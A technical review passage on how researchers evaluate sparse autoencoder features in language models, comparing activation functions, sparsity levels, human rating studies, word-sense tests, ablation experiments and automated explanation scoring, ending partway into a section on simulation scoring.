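# Evaluating the quality of features learned by sparse autoencoders in language models

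## What a sparse autoencoder learns, and what would make a feature good

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that expresses the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, as a sum of a few learned directions. Mechanistic interpretability researchers train SAEs in the hope that each direction will represent one recognisable concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or public transport. Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers cannot directly check whether an SAE has found them. They use indirect tests instead, which can disagree with one another.

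The subject model is the language model under study. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every token. The SAE takes this vector as input. A unit of the SAE is called a latent, and a feature is the concept that a latent supposedly represents. Many papers use "feature" for both, which obscures the question of whether a given latent corresponds to any concept at all. An evaluation has to settle that question.

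### Why single neurons are hard to read

In large language models, a single neuron (one position in an activation vector) rarely seems to respond to only one thing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on the context. Such a neuron is polysemantic, and an observer learns little from knowing that it is active.

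The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that partly overlap. Elhage and colleagues set out the idea in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), where they trained small networks on synthetic data. In one case, a network embedded five features in two dimensions. Two dimensions allow only two directions at right angles, so five features must interfere with each other. The interference is tolerable if the features are sparse, meaning that only a few are present in any one input.

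To see why, suppose that the five features are arrows of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle, and that an observer measures a feature by projecting the activation vector onto its arrow. If only that feature is present, the measurement is 1. If only a neighbouring feature is present, it is 0.31, and if only one of the two far features is present, it is −0.81, which a rule that discards negative values will remove. A feature that occurs alone is therefore easy to identify. But when both neighbours of an absent feature occur together, the absent feature measures 0.62 and could appear to be weakly present. The same geometry explains polysemantic neurons. If one arrow lies along the horizontal axis, a neuron that reads this axis responds positively to that feature and to both of its neighbours.

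Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons for all its features, and that methods like SAEs can return readable directions even when there is no superposition. Readable SAE latents are therefore weak evidence that the subject model represents its features in superposition.

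### The encoder, the decoder and the training objective

An SAE consists of two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the activation vector and z lists the activations of the latents, which usually far outnumber the entries of x. The encoder matrix W_enc and bias b_enc give each latent a pre-activation, and the activation function σ sets most of these to zero. Each column of W_dec is one latent's direction. The decoder reconstructs the input as x̂, the sum of these columns weighted by z, plus the constant b_dec. In the five-arrow example, a perfect SAE would have one latent per arrow, and z would show which arrows made up a given point.

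Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, write the training objective in a form that covers most designs. Leaving out the auxiliary terms that some designs add, it is:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity among the latents, and λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. The natural choice for S is the number of non-zero entries in z, but this number changes in jumps, so gradient descent, the standard training procedure, cannot minimize it directly. Early SAEs instead used the L1 norm, which is the sum of the activations. The L1 norm penalizes the size of an activation as well as its presence, which makes the active latents too weak, an effect called shrinkage. The penalty can also fall without any latent switching off, because halving every activation and doubling every decoder column halves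 the penalty and leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Designers prevent this by fixing the length of the columns or by including that length in the penalty.

Neither term in the training loss measures whether a feature corresponds to a concept or whether people can understand it. Researchers hope that sparse solutions will also be meaningful.

### Four rules for which latents stay on

ReLU, the oldest of the activation functions in use, sets negative pre-activations to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI adopted it from earlier work on autoencoders and applied it to language models in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent, sets pre-activations below it to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. The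 table shows four latents on a single token because TopK compares latents on the same token.

| Pre-activation | ReLU | TopK, k = 1 | JumpReLU, threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Latents active | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Rajamanoharan and colleagues consider a latent whose pre-activation is high when its feature is present and low, but sometimes above zero, when the feature is absent. Under ReLU, those low positive values count as activity. Lowering the bias by, say, 0.3 would remove a low value such as 0.1, but it would also cut 0.9 to 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.1. JumpReLU's threshold removes the original 0.1 and leaves the two larger values unchanged.

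TopK allots the same number of latents to every token, however much or little there is to represent. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) relaxed this constraint. BatchTopK keeps the largest pre-activations across a whole training batch, so k is only the average number kept per token. Suppose the token in the table shares a batch with a second token whose pre-activations are 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1. With k = 1, BatchTopK keeps two pre-activations for the batch. The two largest, 0.9 and 0.4, both belong to the first token, so the second token gets no active latents. After training, a single fixed threshold replaces the batch-wide selection, so that the result for one token does not depend on the others in its batch. In a trained BatchTopK SAE, Bussmann and colleagues counted one active latent on some inputs and more than 80 on others.

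*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) changes the objective instead. A Matryoshka SAE is trained as a series of nested dictionaries: the first few latents, a larger set that contains them, and so on up to the full dictionary. Each dictionary must reconstruct the input on its own, and the loss adds up their errors. This pushes the early latents towards general concepts and leaves the specific ones to the later latents, though reconstruction is slightly worse.

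### Width, L0 and dead latents

An SAE's width is the number of latents it has, and its L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model, with widths of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million. All three had an L0 below 300.

An SAE's width can overstate how many latents it uses, because some never fire. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it did not fire over a sample of 10 million tokens. Roughly 2% of latents were dead in their smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million working latents. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead when they did nothing to prevent it. They then initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder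 and added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error. With these changes, only 7% of latents were dead in an SAE with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4 activations.

### Why a low reconstruction error proves little

Reconstruction error is easy to compute, and much of the work on SAE design has aimed at lowering it for a given L0. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, for instance, compared BatchTopK with competing methods on reconstruction and on the subject model's prediction loss. They did not assess interpretability, but inferred from BatchTopK's similarity to TopK that its latents would be about as interpretable.

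An SAE can reconstruct activations perfectly with a dictionary that contains no structure. Gao and colleagues imagine the limiting case of an SAE with unlimited width and one active latent per input, which could have a separate latent for each possible activation vector. Its error and L0 would both be as low as possible.

Real SAEs are far from that limit, but the sparsity term affects them in the same way. For a text about a red triangle, an SAE can use two latents, one for "red" and one for "triangle", or a single latent for "red triangle". Both give the same reconstruction, but the single latent is sparser, so the objective favours it even if the subject model represents colour and shape separately. The Matryoshka paper describes this as one of several distortions caused by the sparsity term. Another is absorption, in which a latent for a general concept does not fire because a latent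 for a more specific one fires in its place.

With invented data, researchers know the true features, so they can measure the gap directly. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained four types of SAE on data in which some features were much more common than others. All four reached an explained variance of 0.71, meaning that their reconstructions reproduced 71% of the variation in the data. But the TopK SAE recovered 43% of the true features, and the JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs recovered between 7% and 9%. The features they found were almost exclusively the most frequent ones, which makes sense because common features account for much of the error that an SAE can remove. In a simpler setting, BatchTopK matched only 3 of 3,200 true features with a cosine similarity above 0.8 (1 means that two directions coincide, and 0 that they are at right angles). The experiment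 shows that high explained variance and poor recovery can occur together, but how far its figures apply to language models depends on how closely the invented data resemble real activations.

A more demanding version of the test puts the reconstruction back into the subject model and measures how much worse the model predicts the next token. Gao and colleagues report 98.2% fidelity for their GPT-4 SAE on the usual scale, where 0% is the loss after deleting the activations. This baseline can mislead because deletion does so much damage that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. They preferred to express the result in terms of training compute. With the SAE's reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

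The training loss still has some use as a guide to feature quality. Templeton and colleagues found that, with the sparsity coefficient fixed at a reasonable value, dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable latents. They used the loss as a guide but said they had little confidence that it was the best one. It is probably fair to treat a very poor reconstruction as a warning, but a good one as little evidence about the individual latents.

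### The missing answer key

Most test sets in machine learning come with correct answers, but there are none for the features an SAE should find. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) names this as the basic difficulty in evaluating SAEs. Training a language model produces internal representations but no record of what they are. Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of how many features Claude 3 Sonnet contained and thought they had probably missed most of them, perhaps by orders of magnitude. Barez and colleagues stress that some of a model's concepts may have no human name. A latent for one of these would look like a failure to any human judge.

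There may not even be one correct list of features. The theory of sparse dictionaries can guarantee recovery of the true directions if they exist and are close enough to perpendicular to one another. Barez and colleagues think that language models probably don't meet the second condition. They also note that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their latents, and that the frequent, semantically clear ones are the most stable. So at least some latents must depend on the random starting point.

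Researchers have no answer key to check latents against, so they use substitutes. They ask people to read the texts on which a latent fires and judge whether those texts have something in common. They collect labelled data, such as film reviews marked as positive or negative, and look for a latent that separates the labels. They use ontologies, which are curated lists of concepts with relations such as "is a kind of" and contain far more concepts than one research team could label. They also have a language model write an explanation of a latent, then test how well the explanation predicts where the latent fires. Each method relies on human ideas of what counts as a concept, either directly or through the text used to train the language model that writes the explanations.

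Synthetic data avoid that problem. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates activation vectors from known feature directions, so an evaluator can measure how closely each latent matches the nearest true direction. All the true features are known, but they are invented, so the results may not carry over to real language models.

### Counting hits and misses

Most of these tests end by comparing where the latent fired with where the concept was present. For example, someone who believes a latent stands for female names might check it on ten tokens.

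| Token | Latent's activation | Female name? |
|---|---|---|
| Mary | 4 | yes |
| Jane | 3 | yes |
| Sarah | 3 | yes |
| Lily | 0 | yes |
| queen | 1 | no |
| dress | 1 | no |
| river, blue, seven, ran | 0 each | no |

Precision is the share of firings that are correct. The latent fired on five tokens, three of them female names, so its precision is 3/5, or 0.60. Recall is the share of actual cases on which it fired. It fired on three of the four female names, so its recall is 3/4, or 0.75. A latent can have high precision but low recall if it fires only on "Mary", or high recall but low precision if it fires on every token. F1 is high only when both are high. It is calculated as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.67 here.

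Plain accuracy, the share of tokens classified correctly, is misleading for rare concepts. If one token in a hundred is a female name, a latent that never fires classifies 99% of tokens correctly. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on tokens that have the concept and the accuracy on tokens that do not. A latent that never fires then scores 0.5, however rare the concept is. In the table, the two rates are 3/4 and 4/6, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.71.

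All of these measures consider only whether the latent fired. The Pearson correlation also takes account of how strongly it fired. It divides the covariance of two columns of numbers by the product of their standard deviations, and it ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect positive one. With "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, the activations in the table have a correlation of 0.72 with the labels. If every firing counts as 1, the correlation drops to 0.41. The difference comes from "queen" and "dress", on which the latent fired wrongly but weakly.

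Precision and recall also swap depending on which column counts as the truth. In the table, the label is the truth and the latent is the prediction. When researchers score a written explanation, the latent's firing is the truth and the explanation provides the prediction.

### How Gao and colleagues proposed to judge latents in 2024

Gao and colleagues made an early attempt to assemble a set of such tests in the paper that promoted TopK. They argued that a better balance of reconstruction and sparsity is not the purpose of an SAE, and proposed measuring three properties in addition to the effect on the subject model's predictions.

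One of the measures Gao and colleagues used was whether an SAE recovers the features that a good SAE should contain. They gathered 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as identifying the sentiment or language of a text. For each task, they fitted a simple classifier to every latent separately and kept the best result. The test takes little compute, and SAE training doesn't use the labels. Gao and colleagues conceded that the test was noisy and rested on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

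Gao and colleagues also evaluated explainability. They worried about explanations that are too broad, such as "fires on the word stop" for a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". This explanation covers every firing, so its recall is perfect, but it also predicts many firings that never happen. It had scored high under an earlier method. Measuring precision with GPT-4 as the judge was too expensive, so they used a cruder tool, Neuron to Graph. It takes passages on which a latent fires, cuts each one down to the shortest ending that still activates the latent, and tests which of the remaining tokens are unnecessary. This produces word patterns with wildcards, whose precision and recall a program can check with little computation. These patterns capture only simple latents.

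Their last proposal was to test what happens when a latent is removed. They reasoned that if a latent is a natural unit of the model's computation, removing it should change a few of the model's predictions and leave most alone. They deleted latents one at a time in GPT-2 small, an old language model, and recorded the change in the score of every possible next token over 16 token positions. They then computed the effective share of these scores that had changed, which is near 100% if the effect is spread evenly and near 0% if it falls on only a few scores. The share was 10–14% for latents and about 60% for single entries of the activation vector.

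Wider SAEs generally did better on these measures. Raising L0 improved the recovery of known features and the sparsity of effects but made the latents harder to explain, so someone choosing an SAE by its explanations would pick a different L0 from someone choosing by performance on labelled tasks. Gao and colleagues also reported that a large fraction of randomly sampled activations, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single concept well. The advantage of width did not prove general either. In 2025, the Matryoshka paper stated that larger SAEs reach a lower training loss but often do worse when researchers use them.

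## Human raters and words with several meanings: does the activation function matter?

Gao and colleagues' measures can all be computed automatically, but people are the natural judges of whether a latent represents a recognisable concept. Two groups have used human judgement to compare activation functions, and their results seem to conflict. In a 2024 study, raters found latents from TopK and JumpReLU SAEs about equally easy to interpret. In a 2025 test on pairs of sentences labelled for word meaning, ReLU came first, JumpReLU second and TopK last. But these SAEs also differed in L0, so the ranking may have little to do with the activation function.

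### A blind rating study of three designs

Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran the 2024 study to check whether JumpReLU's better reconstructions came with less interpretable features. They compared JumpReLU with TopK and Gated SAEs, but not with ReLU. A Gated SAE computes two pre-activations for each latent, one that determines whether the latent is on and one that sets its strength. If the two share their weights up to a scaling factor, as they did here, a Gated SAE is mathematically equivalent to a JumpReLU SAE, and only the training loss differs. The study therefore compared two activation functions, one of them trained in two ways.

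All the SAEs had about 131,000 latents. The subject model was Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight language model from Google. For each design, the researchers chose three layers and three places within each layer: the output of the attention block, the output of the feed-forward block, and the residual stream, which is the running sum that carries information from one layer to the next. At each place they picked the SAEs with an L0 closest to 20, 75 and 150. This gave 27 SAEs per design and 81 in total.

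Five raters each judged one latent from every SAE, in random order and without knowing the SAE's design. They saw summary information about the latent and examples of text from its whole range of activation. They then answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether the latent was mostly monosemantic, meaning that it responded to one thing, and wrote a short explanation where they could. They gave 405 ratings, or 135 per design, and the answers had a similar distribution for all three designs.

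A similar distribution is only informative if the study could have detected a difference. Rajamanoharan and colleagues give no power calculation, but the sample size allows a rough one. Suppose that raters answer "Yes" for a share p of latents and that there are n ratings per design. A conventional significance test then has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between two designs of about

d ≈ 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

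With p = 0.5 and n = 135, d is 0.17, or 17 percentage points. If 50% of TopK latents and 60% of JumpReLU latents were truly interpretable, the study would have missed the difference more often than not. Detecting a gap of 5 points would take almost 1,600 ratings per design. Each design had only 45 ratings at each L0, enough to detect a gap of about 30 points, so the study could not show whether the best design depends on how many latents are active. In an automated check on 1,000 latents from each SAE, a language model wrote explanations and predicted activations from them. JumpReLU SAEs had a slightly higher average score than Gated SAEs, but scores varied much more among latents of the same design.

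The raters also had little chance of seeing latents that fire on over 10% of tokens. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs tend to have more of these than Gated SAEs do, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that those in JumpReLU SAEs were often harder to interpret. They make up fewer than 0.06% of latents, or under 80 in an SAE of this width, so a random sample of 135 would probably contain none. But if 80 latents each fired on a tenth of all tokens, eight of them would be active on an average token, so someone using an SAE to read a particular text would encounter them much more often than the raters did.

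### One word, two meanings

In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) addressed the narrower question of whether an SAE uses different latents for different meanings of the same word. They took sentence pairs from the Word-in-Context dataset. The sentences in each pair share a target word, and the pair is labelled by whether that word has the same meaning in both. They kept pairs whose target word is a single token in GPT-2 small, so that each word has one activation vector to examine. This left 1,112 pairs, half labelled "same" and half "different".

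They insert each sentence into a fixed template, run the subject model on it and apply the SAE at the target word. They record only which latent has the highest activation there. A pair counts as correct if it is labelled "same" and both sentences have the same top latent, or if it is labelled "different" and their top latents differ.

The word "space" means the region beyond the Earth in "The astronauts walked in outer space without a tether" and a gap in "The space between his teeth", so the pair is labelled "different". Minegishi and colleagues found that a different latent was the most active in each sentence, so the pair counts as correct. To see what the latents represented, they used the logit lens, which multiplies a latent's decoder direction by the subject model's output matrix to show which next tokens the latent makes more likely. The top tokens included "flight", "shuttle" and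 "gravity" for the astronaut sentence, and "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated" for the teeth sentence. These lists fit the two meanings fairly well, though "shuttle" appears in both.

Another pair combines "They stopped at an open space in the jungle" with the sentence about teeth, and is labelled "same" because both uses mean an empty area. To get this pair right, an SAE must have the same latent most active in both sentences. An SAE with one latent for clearings and another for small gaps would get it wrong, even if both latents were clear to a human reader. The labels therefore determine how finely an SAE can divide a word's meanings without being marked wrong.

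A pair can also be counted as correct for the wrong reason. For "ball", one sentence is about a dance and the other about a ball rolling into a pocket. The strongest latent in the dance sentence had top tokens including "oons", "istics" and "park", which complete "balloons", "ballistics" and "ballpark". That latent seems to represent "ball" as the start of a longer word and has no obvious link to dancing, but the pair still counts as correct because a different latent was strongest in the other sentence. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest latent may reflect something other than the word's meaning, and suggest comparing the whole pattern of activations in future. This would also help with near ties. If two latents had activations of 5.0 and 4.9 in one sentence and 4.9 and 5.0 in the other, the current rule would treat almost identical patterns as different.

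### How secure is the ranking?

Minegishi and colleagues compared activation functions on SAEs with 24,576 latents, trained on layer 4 of GPT-2 small, where activation vectors have 768 entries. They tried TopK with k = 384, 192 and 96. They treated "same latent" as the positive answer, so recall is the share of same-meaning pairs with the same top latent, and precision is the share of pairs with the same top latent that have the same meaning. The table shows JumpReLU with a learned threshold that starts at 0.001. The precision values for ReLU and for TopK with k = 192 are calculated from the published recall and F1. The last row shows what an SAE would score if every sentence had the same top latent.

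| SAE at layer 4 | L0 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 531 | 0.66 | 0.903 | 0.762 |
| JumpReLU | 729 | 0.500 | 0.995 | 0.667 |
| TopK, k = 384 | 383 | 0.694 | 0.620 | 0.655 |
| TopK, k = 192 | 190 | 0.52 | 0.754 | 0.617 |
| TopK, k = 96 | up to 96 | 0.525 | 0.881 | 0.649 |
| One latent always on top | – | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.667 |

ReLU has the highest F1, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK. But JumpReLU's F1 of 0.667 only matches that of the SAE in which one latent is always the most active, and its precision and recall are almost identical to that SAE's. In nearly every pair, whatever the label, the same JumpReLU latent was the most active in both sentences, possibly because one latent fires strongly on almost every input. JumpReLU's F1 therefore doesn't show that it can tell the meanings apart.

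F1 does not count pairs correctly judged "different". Accuracy counts both kinds of correct pair, and because the labels are evenly split, giving the same answer for every pair scores 0.50. The published precision and recall imply an accuracy of 0.50 for JumpReLU and 0.67 for TopK with k = 384, which reverses their order by F1. The figures for ReLU do not quite agree. Its F1 and recall imply an accuracy of 0.72, but Minegishi and colleagues list 0.66 for a ReLU SAE of the same width at the same layer. By accuracy, then, ReLU is either somewhat ahead of TopK or level with it, and JumpReLU is at chance.

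Recall rose as k decreased, from 0.62 at k = 384 to 0.75 at k = 192 and 0.88 at k = 96. Minegishi and colleagues present this as a benefit of greater sparsity. However, the number of different-meaning pairs that shared a top latent also rose, from about 150 of 556 at k = 384 to about 440 at k = 96, and accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.54.

The order of JumpReLU and TopK is also unstable across layers. At layer 6, the published F1 is 0.751 for ReLU, 0.632 for TopK with k = 192 and 0.620 for JumpReLU. This reversal is uncertain, because JumpReLU's published precision and recall there imply an F1 of 0.647, which would put it ahead of TopK. In an appendix, Minegishi and colleagues describe JumpReLU as better than both ReLU and TopK on F1, precision and recall, which contradicts their main text. ReLU's lead in F1, which appears at both layers, is the only part of the ranking that holds up under these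 checks.

Width cannot explain that lead, since all of these SAEs had the same number of latents. But width does make comparisons with other studies difficult. At layer 6, the accuracy of ReLU SAEs rose from 0.50 with 6,144 latents to 0.67 with 98,304. The scores also depend on the training data, which were normally sentences from Word-in-Context itself. When Minegishi and colleagues used general text instead, recall rose and precision fell. They also tested SAEs released by other groups. A ReLU SAE for GPT-2 small had an F1 of 0.73 and a JumpReLU SAE for Gemma 2 2B had 0.60, but these two SAEs differ in subject model, layer and training data as well as activation function.

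### The effect of L0

The L0 values in the table range from under 100 to 729 and differ for every activation function. These differences matter because L0 can change what an SAE learns even when everything else stays the same. Minegishi and colleagues also trained a TopK SAE with k = 768, whose L0 of 760 is close to JumpReLU's 729, but they list no F1 for it.

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) demonstrated this on synthetic data with 50 known features, of which 11 were present on average. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture. Each latent included a positive component of any feature that often occurred with its own, and a negative component of any feature that rarely did. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that in a language model, a latent for French poetry might include a meaningless negative component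 of Harry Potter. An L0 of 18 also produced mixtures, but many latents were correct.

The training loss encourages this mixing. An SAE that can use only 5 latents for 11 features leaves a lot out, but it can reduce its error if each latent includes a little of the features that usually occur with its own. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an SAE from the true directions and restricted it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with mixed latents. They also proved that when L0 is too low, gradient descent moves away from the correct solution even if it starts there. Comparing reconstruction at a fixed low L0 can therefore favour the worse dictionary.

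Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model's activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated a suitable value by training SAEs at many values of L0 and measuring how much the latents' decoder directions overlapped. Latents that mix the same features should have more similar directions, so a sharp rise in overlap suggests that L0 has become too low. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the rise began just below an L0 of about 200. Sparse probing, which classifies labelled texts by reading a few latents, also worked best near 200.

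They then compared JumpReLU with BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. At low L0, the two had similar overlap and similarly poor probing results. At high L0, JumpReLU did much better at probing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that JumpReLU's separate thresholds help, because an L0 that is too high for some latents can still be too low for others, and BatchTopK's single threshold cannot allow for this. If they are right, the activation function matters, but the size of its effect depends on L0. The SAEs in the 2024 rater study had an L0 between about 20 and 150, roughly the range in which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found little difference. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso studied a smaller model and used BatchTopK rather than TopK, so the agreement between the two studies is suggestive at best.

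### Training can differ even when L0 does not

The L0 values in the table of results on word meanings suggest that the SAEs differed in more than their activation function. The JumpReLU SAE had an L0 of 729 and the ReLU SAE had 531, but given the same pre-activations, JumpReLU can never leave more latents on than ReLU. The two encoders must therefore have produced different pre-activations, so training led them to different solutions. The activation function may have contributed to this, since it changes the gradients during training, but so may the sparsity penalty and its strength. The published scores are not enough to separate these causes.

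SAEs with the same final L0 can still differ because of how they were trained. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained two more BatchTopK SAEs on their invented data, both with the same width and a final L0 of 11, the correct value. The two differed only in how L0 changed during training. In one, L0 began at 20 and fell gradually, and the SAE learned the correct features. In the other, L0 began at 2 and rose, and many latents were still wrong at the end.

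In *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison on a real language model. They trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They changed the loss of a TopK SAE with k = 128 to penalize reconstruction error from the strongest latent alone, from the strongest two, and so on up to all 128. An automatic interpretability score measured how well a latent's written explanation predicted where it fires. Ordinary TopK SAEs scored lower at an L0 of 128 than at 32, but with the new loss the two scores were almost the same. So both L0 and the training loss affected interpretability while the rule for keeping latents stayed the same. The researchers did not confirm the result with human judges.

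### Comparisons that hold more constant

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, came closer to isolating the effect of the activation function. They studied latents that respond to a single word, such as "Manhattan", and its variants. The latent for a given word is easy to find in two different SAEs, which makes the comparison between SAEs fair. The researchers deleted each latent's contribution from the subject model's activations and measured how far the word fell in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. A large fall means the model relied on the direction the latent had captured. This tests causal effect and does not show whether people would find the latent clear.

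The first comparison, on Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 1B, set Google's published JumpReLU SAEs (Gemma Scope) against BatchTopK SAEs published by an independent developer. Across 627 matched pairs of latents, deleting a BatchTopK latent lowered the word's rank by an average of 278 places, compared with 196 for a Gemma Scope latent. The larger drop may not reflect an advantage of BatchTopK itself, because the BatchTopK SAEs were also twice as wide and had a different training history.

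Cho and colleagues then compared TopK and JumpReLU SAEs from the same developer, trained on layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B with 18,432 latents each and the same kind of decoder. Across 142 matched pairs, the direction of the difference reversed, with an average fall of 311 places for JumpReLU and 200 for TopK (p = 0.036). They concluded that the activation function alone could not explain the differences between published families, which left the training recipe as the main remaining explanation. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because the second comparison used TopK instead of BatchTopK.

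It also controlled L0 only partly. The TopK SAEs had k = 25, 50, 75 and 100, the JumpReLU SAEs had an L0 of 14, 26 and 95, and Cho and colleagues do not explain which they paired with which. They also report, separately for each of these SAEs, the average change in the word's logit, the raw score from which the model computes the word's probability. A more negative change means more damage.

| L0 | TopK | JumpReLU |
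|---|---|---|
| 14 | – | −0.041 |
| 25 (TopK), 26 (JumpReLU) | −0.152 | −0.039 |
| 50 | −0.094 | – |
| 75 | −0.060 | – |
| 100 (TopK), 95 (JumpReLU) | −0.036 | −0.043 |

With about 25 active latents, deleting a TopK latent did nearly four times as much damage as deleting a JumpReLU latent. With about 100, JumpReLU was slightly ahead. Which activation function does better therefore depends on L0, even between SAEs with the same width, developer and layer. It also depends on the measure, since JumpReLU did better on the average fall in rank and TopK did better on the logit at low L0.

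Cho and colleagues also compared two JumpReLU SAEs on the same layer, one from Gemma Scope and one from the independent developer. The median damage was 0.51 for Gemma Scope and 2.06 for the other, on a base-2 logarithmic scale, so SAEs with the same activation function can give very different results. Cho and colleagues suggest that part of the difference comes from the length of the decoder columns, which is fixed at 1 in Gemma Scope but not in the other SAE.

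Cho and colleagues also counted single-word latents in SAEs of equal width on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The share was between 0.92% and 0.99% for ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU. This similarity is weak evidence that the activation function makes no difference, because their selection rule considers only the top 1% of latents in each SAE, so the shares could not have differed much unless one was low. The share was 0.38% for a Gated SAE, although a Gated SAE can compute the same function as a JumpReLU SAE. This again suggests that the difference comes from the training loss, provided that the SAEs had a similar L0, which they do not report for this comparison.

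The strictest way to isolate the activation function is to change it after training. Balagansky and colleagues took a TopK SAE with k = 64 and replaced TopK with a fixed JumpReLU threshold, set so that 64 latents were still active on average. The weights, width and training data stayed the same. Explained variance fell from 0.858 to 0.851. For a BatchTopK SAE, the same change raised it by 0.001. So once an SAE has learned its directions, selecting among them with a threshold instead of TopK makes little difference to reconstruction. The experiment does not show how the activation function affects what an SAE learns during training, and they did not check whether the latents were as easy to interpret after the swap.

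### What the matched comparisons support

Among SAEs of similar width and L0, there is no good evidence that people find latents from TopK or JumpReLU SAEs easier to understand. The rating study makes a very large difference unlikely, but it could easily have missed a difference of 10 points. Some evidence suggests that the activation function matters for other purposes. JumpReLU seems to be better for probing when many latents are active, and TopK latents seem to have larger individual effects when few are. Each of these results comes from a single layer of Gemma 2 2B.

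None of these matched studies had human raters assess ReLU latents or tested them on word meanings at the same L0 as the alternatives. ReLU's lead on words with several meanings is therefore still unexplained. It could come from the function itself, from an L0 that happened to suit GPT-2 small, or from how Minegishi and colleagues trained the other SAEs. A fair test would train SAEs with all three functions on the same data at several shared values of L0, with a few random starting points for each, and compare their accuracy on the sentence pairs. This would take little compute or labeling work, since GPT-2 small is a small model and the labels already exist.

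## Scoring an explanation by what it predicts

People cannot judge millions of latents one by one, so researchers have language models do most of the work. The models write an explanation of each latent, then use it to predict where the latent fires. Scores based on these predictions agree fairly well with human judgement. However, they detect overly narrow explanations better than overly broad ones, and a latent can score well even if it fails to fire on many texts about its concept.

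### From activating texts to a score

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023) introduced this method for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen et al., 2025) adapted it to SAE latents and made it cheap enough to run on millions of them.

The first step is to run the subject model and the SAE over a large body of text and record where each latent fires. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens, split into passages of 256 tokens. In an SAE with 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% of the latents at each layer never fired on this sample, so they had no activations to explain.

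Next, the explainer receives examples of text that activates the latent. Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, as the explainer and gave it 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their activations listed. For one latent, the excerpts included "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back". The resulting explanation was that the latent fires on prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return.

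The scorer then reads the explanation and a set of new excerpts, and predicts which excerpts the latent fires in. A program compares these predictions with the recorded activations. In their main comparisons, Paulo and colleagues tested each explanation on 100 excerpts in which the latent fired and 100 in which it did not, so a scorer that guessed at random would be right about half the time.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

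Bills and colleagues used simulation, in which the scorer predicts an activation for every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and actual activations, so an explanation scores well by identifying the right tokens and, to a lesser extent, how strongly each one activates the neuron. A neuron or latent is inactive on most text, so random passages contain few activations to predict. Researchers therefore usually mix random passages with those on which the activation was highest.

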